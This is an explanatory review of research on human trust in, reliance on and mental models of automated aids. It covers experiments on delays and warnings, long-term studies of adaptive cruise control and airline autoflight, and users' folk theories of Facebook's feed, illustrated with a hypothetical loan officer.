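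The two delays differed too much to show that delays can reduce over-reliance but not under-reliance. People who trusted the AI had 10 seconds to think about advice they could see, while people who distrusted it had 10 seconds with nothing new to think about. An equal test would give distrustful people time to look at the advice too. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when they gave distrustful people reasons for the AI's answer and made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell whether the reasons or the wait helped.

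### Asking people about their trust

People in that experiment rated their trust 30 times, and giving these ratings might have changed what they did. Psychologists have found that answering a questionnaire can influence later behaviour (the question-behaviour effect). For example, a loan officer who has just rated her trust in the aid at two out of seven might feel she ought to overrule it.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, looked for this effect among 149 people who judged patterns of shapes with an AI's help. They asked about trust before either the first or second block of problems, using either a longer or a shorter questionnaire. Neither the timing nor the length changed how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. Half the people did the first block before being asked about trust, so their results in that block can be compared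 directly with those of people who had already been asked. With only 149 people, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

People's ratings of trust were only weakly related to how often they agreed with the AI. Their rate of agreement matched the reliability that the instructions had stated for the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason report a much stronger relation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but they grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so the correlation can be very high even if trust is a poor guide to what one person will do next.

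The questionnaire result is reassuring for researchers who want to measure trust more than once, but asking officers how the aid works could still change how they use it.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is easier to add than a delay, and many chatbots already show one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested an instruction to stay sceptical in four experiments with 131 people in total. In two of them, people sorted coloured shapes into two types, and in the other two they judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then came back on another day to do it with advice from a supposed AI.

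The researchers told all participants that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. They told half of them to use its advice. They told the other half that some errors might be obvious to humans, that human intuition could help detect others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but in the middle of the session its accuracy dropped to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, before returning to 90%.

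Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a statistic for how well someone can tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The average was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it, which corresponds to about 68% and 82% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. The advice improved d′ by 0.89 for people given the ordinary instruction and by 0.85 for people given the sceptical one, a difference of roughly half a percentage point in correct answers.

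| | Ordinary instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Final answer matched right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |

The sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice and wasn't clearly better at resisting wrong advice. Their trust ratings didn't differ measurably from the other group's. Trust fell in both groups when the advice got worse and didn't recover when the advice improved, although performance did.

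The sceptical instruction may not have made people work harder. They read it once, before judging 216 pictures. It also gave them no information about which pictures the AI would get wrong.

Other warnings have had more success. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 experiment in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, and note that it stayed on the screen throughout. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments with medical tasks in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases. People can watch for the pattern in a biased AI's mistakes, but the mistakes in the picture experiments were random.

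### Looking for faults

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, found that people on average rated a chatbot as more trustworthy after looking for its faults, whether or not they had found a problem. The study asked 254 Americans to investigate whether the chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They held 551 conversations with it and flagged any problems they noticed.

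According to the University of Maryland's article about the research, *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, many people treated their session as a personal audit of the chatbot. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. If they found none, they assumed the chatbot was reliable, though they could easily miss subtler biases.

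A test that a bad system would probably pass is weak evidence that a system is good. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a hidden bias, and her questions would reveal it only 10% of the time. If she finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If she had expected her questions to reveal the bias 90% of the time, the same result would lower her estimate to 9%. An overconfident tester therefore has good reason, given what she believes about her questions, to trust the chatbot much more.

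This can't explain why trust also rose among people who did find problems. Effort justification could, since they had worked hard too. A simpler explanation is that they enjoyed using the chatbot. Tolsdorf and colleagues think people judged it by surface cues, especially how well it performed and how useful it seemed. Its useful answers may have outweighed the faults. Comparing ratings before and after can't separate the effect of probing from that of ordinary use without another group that chats with it for the same time but doesn't look for faults.

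In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment that leaves similar uncertainty. People made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight if they could ask for an explanation, but also if they received one without asking, so the content of the explanation may have been enough to cause the effect.

### When people choose how hard to work

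Many studies measure people's effort instead of assigning it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), for example, recorded when people moved the mouse over a chatbot's citations to check them. People who checked tended to rate the answers as less trustworthy. Checking may have lowered their trust, since some of the citations were random, but people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it.

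Suppose five loan officers distrust the aid from their first day and check 20 verdicts each, while five others trust it and check two each. Even if checking changes nobody's mind, the officers who check most will report the least trust. Confusion can also produce this pattern. An officer may spend hours on the aid's verdicts because they baffle her, and still distrust it because she doesn't understand it. A researcher who saw only her hours and her trust rating might conclude that the effort caused her distrust.

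Measuring trust beforehand only partly solves the problem, because two officers who both initially rate their trust at four out of seven may still differ in how confused they are, how much time they have or how much they enjoy puzzles. The researcher has to assign the extra work at random to remove all such differences on average.

One suitable experiment would assign loan officers to three groups and show them all the same past verdicts and the same information about who repaid. The first group would try to work out the aid's rule. Each officer in the second would read what one officer in the first had concluded, right or wrong. The third would neither be asked to work out the rule nor see any conclusions. The second and third groups would also do some unrelated work to keep the total time equal. Everyone would rate their trust in the aid before and after, then decide on new applications,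 including some from doctors and shop assistants.

If officers who worked out a rule trusted the aid more than officers who read the same rule, effort justification would be a plausible reason. If they trusted it less, the work might have annoyed them or made them notice more errors. The researcher could separate these two explanations by repeating the experiment at a bank where the aid makes no mistakes, since annoyance should still lower trust there but officers would have no errors to notice. The decisions about doctors and shop assistants would show whether the officers had become more selective or were just rejecting more advice of every kind.

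Some officers in the first group would ignore the instruction, and some in the third would look for the rule without being told to. The researcher would have to keep them all in their randomly assigned groups. Removing the officers who ignored the instruction would leave a first group of people who chose to work hard, perhaps because they already distrusted the aid.

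## Studies of people who use a system for days or weeks

A typical experiment with an automated aid lasts an hour or less, but a loan officer may use one for years. Over that time she may meet unusual applicants and drop a theory about the aid's rules if the theory keeps failing. She may also forget what the manual said and grow confident in a theory she has never checked.

### Ruling out wrong guesses

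In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks. Screens outside their managers' offices showed how interruptible each manager was on a scale from red to green. A statistical model estimated this from keyboard and mouse activity, the windows open on the manager's computer, nearby wireless networks and sound in the room. It had learned from the managers' regular ratings of their own interruptibility over three months. The researchers then stopped the learning so that the model's rule would stay the same while they studied what people believed about it.

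The researchers interviewed each worker once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked what the system could sense, which of those things mattered most, and how the system combined them. For half the workers, the screen also listed the readings that had contributed most to the current colour, such as "talking detected".

The workers improved mainly by ruling things out. They named fewer inputs as the weeks passed, but the average number they got right barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. A larger share of their beliefs was therefore correct. Some of their reasons for ruling things out were poor. One worker guessed correctly that the system had no cameras, reasoning that they would be "too Big Brother". Another wrongly concluded that it ignored sound, because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in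 his office.

The eight workers' ideas about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed. Two thought it went through a list of yes/no rules, and two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance. Three thought it compared current activity with past levels, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When asked why the screen was red when the manager was free, this worker suggested that the manager had finished her task but "hadn't hit the key". The screen listed the system's readings, but the worker took them to be the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. This belief is hard to disprove because any mistake by the system can look like a mistake by the manager.

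Several workers said at the end that they had little faith in their own account, so overconfidence doesn't explain why these ideas lasted. Workers who saw the lists of readings learned no more about the inputs than the others did, and when they learned of a new input, they had usually forgotten it by the following week. But with four people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit from the lists. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the lists were too low-level to help. They showed what the system had sensed but not how it turned this into a colour.

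People also got less experience with the system in six weeks than one might expect. They filled in 43 short surveys at the screens, most of them in the first two weeks, and said they had relied on the display in only nine. The weekly interviews were also a kind of instruction to infer the rules, because someone who expects to be asked how a system works has a reason to think about it. People who use such a system without being interviewed might learn even less.

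### Confidence without understanding

Kulesza and colleagues had 62 participants use a music recommender as they wished over five days, for at least two hours in total. About half first spent an extra 15 minutes learning how it chose songs, and the rest had to work this out for themselves. On the first and last days, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about how to make the recommender play a particular kind of music.

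The people who had the lesson did better on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly between the two. The comparison favoured the taught group, because the lesson had covered each way of adjusting the recommender and the questions tested the same material. That can't explain why the untaught group failed to improve. The recommender never gave reasons for its choices, and nobody told participants which questions they had got wrong.

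The untaught group's average confidence in its account of the recommender rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, while the taught group's fell from 5.6 to 5.3. After five days, the two groups were about equally confident, although the taught group still understood the system much better. Judging by self-ratings alone, it would have seemed that the untaught group had caught up through use.

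Much the same happened over six months with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with this feature. The owners answered the same questionnaire six times, judging 20 statements true or false and describing what the car would do in three traffic situations.

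| | At the start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers about what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Right answers about its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence (share of the maximum rating) | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Owners had little left to learn about what the system did. Their knowledge of its limits rose by about eight percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The rise in their confidence was much clearer.

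Twelve of the 37 owners ended with relatively low scores and high confidence. Carney and colleagues report that low scorers got slightly worse over the six months while high scorers improved. But they had sorted them by their final scores, which was bound to exaggerate any such difference.

At the end, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator where the cruise control failed to respond to hazards such as a slow motorcycle. Those with better scores didn't take over measurably sooner. The researchers then added data from an earlier study, in which they had used screening and training to create one group that understood the system well and another that understood it poorly. In the combined data, people with higher scores reacted faster to all three hazards analysed.

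The new owners knew more than the weak group but less than the strong group. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey conclude in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that six months of driving taught people less than a short but extensive introduction. The gap between the new owners and the strong group probably overstates the value of the introduction, because the researchers chose the strong group partly for what its members already knew.

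### When experience contradicts the description

Most of these owners began with roughly correct ideas. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) tested how experience affects incorrect ones. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, also describes the experiment. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, a third read a correct description of the system, a third read one that left out its problems, and a third read one that added problems that never occurred. The researchers used a questionnaire to track what participants believed about the system.

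| Description | Change in mental model | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed the reference for the others | Rose steadily |
| Left out real problems | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily |
| Added problems that never occurred | Moved towards the correct group's | Started lower, then rose steadily |

With experience, drivers given the idealised description learned about the problems by encountering them, while drivers given the overcritical one stopped expecting problems that never occurred.

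Drivers who knew about the failures in advance trusted the system more with each drive, while those who had to discover them lost trust throughout, even as their understanding improved. All three groups drove the same road with the same system, so the failures alone can't explain why only one group lost trust. Whether learning about a system's faults lowers trust seems to depend partly on what people expected beforehand.

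The drivers also had a visual side task, which they could neglect when they thought the road needed their attention. Correctly informed drivers did less of it in situations that the cruise control might not handle. Drivers with the idealised description began to do the same only after meeting the problem once. Knowing where the system failed therefore changed drivers' behaviour, whether they learned it from the description or from experience. Those who learned from experience had to meet each problem unprepared the first time, which is safe in a simulator but could be fatal on a motorway.

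### Limits that never come up

The drivers who forgot the false warnings were right to do so only because the experimenters had invented the problems. On a real road, drivers can't tell whether a problem they have been warned about doesn't exist or just hasn't happened yet.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on real roads ten times in two months. The manual described real limits of the system, but those that never came up on the route tended to fade from the drivers' mental models.

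Learning, trust and acceptance in this study followed the power law of learning, in which each further session helps less than the one before. For something that should shrink with practice, such as the effort of using the controls, the law is:

effort in session n = effort in session 1 × n^(−b)

Here b sets how fast people learn. If b were 0.3, effort would fall to 62% of its original level by the fifth session and 50% by the tenth, so more than three quarters of the improvement over ten sessions would come in the first five. Beggiato and colleagues found that everything had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. But the drivers repeated one route and may have had little left to learn from it by then, so the levelling doesn't show that they had learned the system's limits in general.

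Drivers can reasonably forget a limit they rarely encounter. Suppose the cruise control misses a stopped lorry once in 1,000 journeys. A driver who makes 500 journeys a year has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of not seeing this happen that year, and every uneventful journey is weak evidence that the manual exaggerated. But even a small chance of hitting a lorry matters, and Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding drivers of limits they haven't encountered.

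Another way is to arrange for people to meet the rare cases. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, had 16 novices make four simulator drives about a week apart. Every drive contained three situations that commonly trouble adaptive cruise control, such as a group of cyclists or heavy fog. In each drive, half the drivers also met two rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes, while the rest met two harmless events, such as passing a row of billboards.

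After each drive, everyone answered 54 questions about the system. Scores rose over the four drives in both groups. The drivers who met rare problems scored higher on average (8.1 versus 5.8 out of 15), trusted the system less and found driving with it more mentally demanding. They also met five problems per drive instead of three, so their higher scores may have come from the number of problems rather than their rarity. Nobody tested the drivers' knowledge before the first drive, and two groups of eight could easily have differed from the start.

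In the common problem situations, the drivers who knew more switched off the cruise control 16% of the time, compared with 26% for the drivers who knew less. Pradhan and colleagues couldn't establish why. Perhaps the drivers who knew more had seen worse problems and considered these minor, or could predict that the system would handle them.

More time might not help the loan officer. If she follows the aid and declines newly qualified doctors, she never finds out that they would have repaid. She does learn of mistaken approvals, because those borrowers default. To discover that the aid is wrong about doctors, she would have to overrule it and lend to some of them, so the more she relies on it, the less likely she is to notice this mistake.

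Distrust can keep people from getting evidence about a system. A car owner who is frightened once while using cruise control may switch it off for good, and will then never see it work well. In studies of ordinary use, people decide how much to use a system, so what they learn about it can affect how much they trust it, and vice versa.

### What experienced pilots still don't know

Even airline pilots, who have formal training, regular practice and strong reasons to understand their automation, have gaps in their knowledge of it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report two studies of how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that can guide an airliner along a programmed route. Pilots became proficient in its standard operations through training and everyday flying. But even with considerable experience, they had trouble keeping track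 of what it was doing in some situations and didn't fully understand how its functions fitted together. Sarter and Woods attribute this partly to opaque interfaces. The studies involved cockpits of more than thirty years ago, so these particular gaps may not exist today.

Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, observed pilots in flight and interviewed them at four points during their first 18 months on the Airbus A320. He analysed which terms they used for the automation and which of those terms they used in similar ways. Pilots first mastered the selected modes, in which they set a target such as a heading themselves. They took longer to learn the managed modes, in which the computer takes its targets from the flight plan, and their mental models of the more complex managed modes were still changing after 18 months. Fifteen pilots started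 the study but only seven gave the last interview, so the final results come from those who stayed.

The slide *After 18 months in service*, from the same research, reports that pilots by then knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, but still had no clear and complete model of its behaviour. They had learned much of its error boundary without learning its rule. The slide contains no figures, but the finding matches what happened to players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game. It also suggests that long use may improve people's reliance on a system more than a test of their understanding would show, at least if they often see it fail.

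### Folk theories

Most users of everyday software have no instructor and no manual that describes its limits. They develop folk theories, informal accounts of how a system works that they piece together from experience, rumour and analogy. One example is the worker's belief that a manager was choosing the colour of the screen.

Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know an algorithm was choosing which posts they saw. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and concluded that the friend had chosen not to share them with them. The researchers then used a program to show each person everything their friends had posted next to what the feed had displayed. Many were surprised or upset at first, especially when the missing posts were from close friends and family.

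People could hardly have corrected this mistake through ordinary use, because the feed looks the same whether the algorithm hides a friend's post or the friend writes nothing. They needed to see the posts the algorithm had hidden, which the program showed them.

Eslami and colleagues contacted the participants again two to six months later. Most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before they knew about the algorithm, but they used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't rule out other reasons for the change. Feeling in control also doesn't prove that participants understood the algorithm, since people can act confidently on a false theory.

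In a second paper the following year, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues described ten folk theories about the feed. Some users thought it favoured friends they interacted with often, some thought it favoured posts with many likes or comments, and some thought it chose posts at random. People also made plans based on these theories. A user who believes the first theory, for instance, might like a cousin's posts to keep seeing them.

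The researchers could describe these theories but couldn't fully assess their accuracy, because Facebook's full rule was secret. Popowski and colleagues could assess the accuracy of people's descriptions of a feed only because they had built its algorithms. Researchers studying a commercial system have to rely on partial checks, such as whether a theory predicts what the system does next. A sample of 40 volunteers also can't show how common each theory is among Facebook users.

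### When the system changes or varies

Tullio and colleagues did not change their system during the study, and Beggiato's simulator used the same cruise control for every drive. Companies update real systems, often without telling users what has changed, so a user's correct mental model can become outdated.

Suppose the bank raises the loan aid's debt limit from 40% to 45% of income. The change affects only applicants between the two figures who haven't held a job for over five years. If they make up 4% of applicants, the officer will read 25 files on average to reach the first changed verdict, and she would still score 96% on a prediction test by using the old rule. If she notices the change, one such approval at 42% proves that the old rule no longer holds, because the aid has always applied its rule without exception.

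A system that gives varying answers removes that certainty. Imagine that the aid follows its rule 90% of the time and gives the opposite verdict otherwise, and that the officer thinks there is a 5% chance the bank has raised the limit. After seeing one approval at 42%, she should put the chance at:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

A second such approval would raise it to about 81%. Until then, she would be right to treat the surprise as a fluke. But someone who always does this will never notice an update, while assuming an update after every surprise means repeatedly replacing a good theory.

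Chatbots often word their answers differently when someone repeats a question, and even their developers can't write down a complete rule to check a user's beliefs against. Suppose a woman suspects that a chatbot gives better answers if she says "please", when 70% of its answers are good either way. If she tries one polite request and one blunt one, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the polite one gets a good answer, which would seem to confirm her suspicion. If politeness really raised the share of good answers from 70% to 80%, she would need nearly 300 requests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, and the company might well update the chatbot before she finished.
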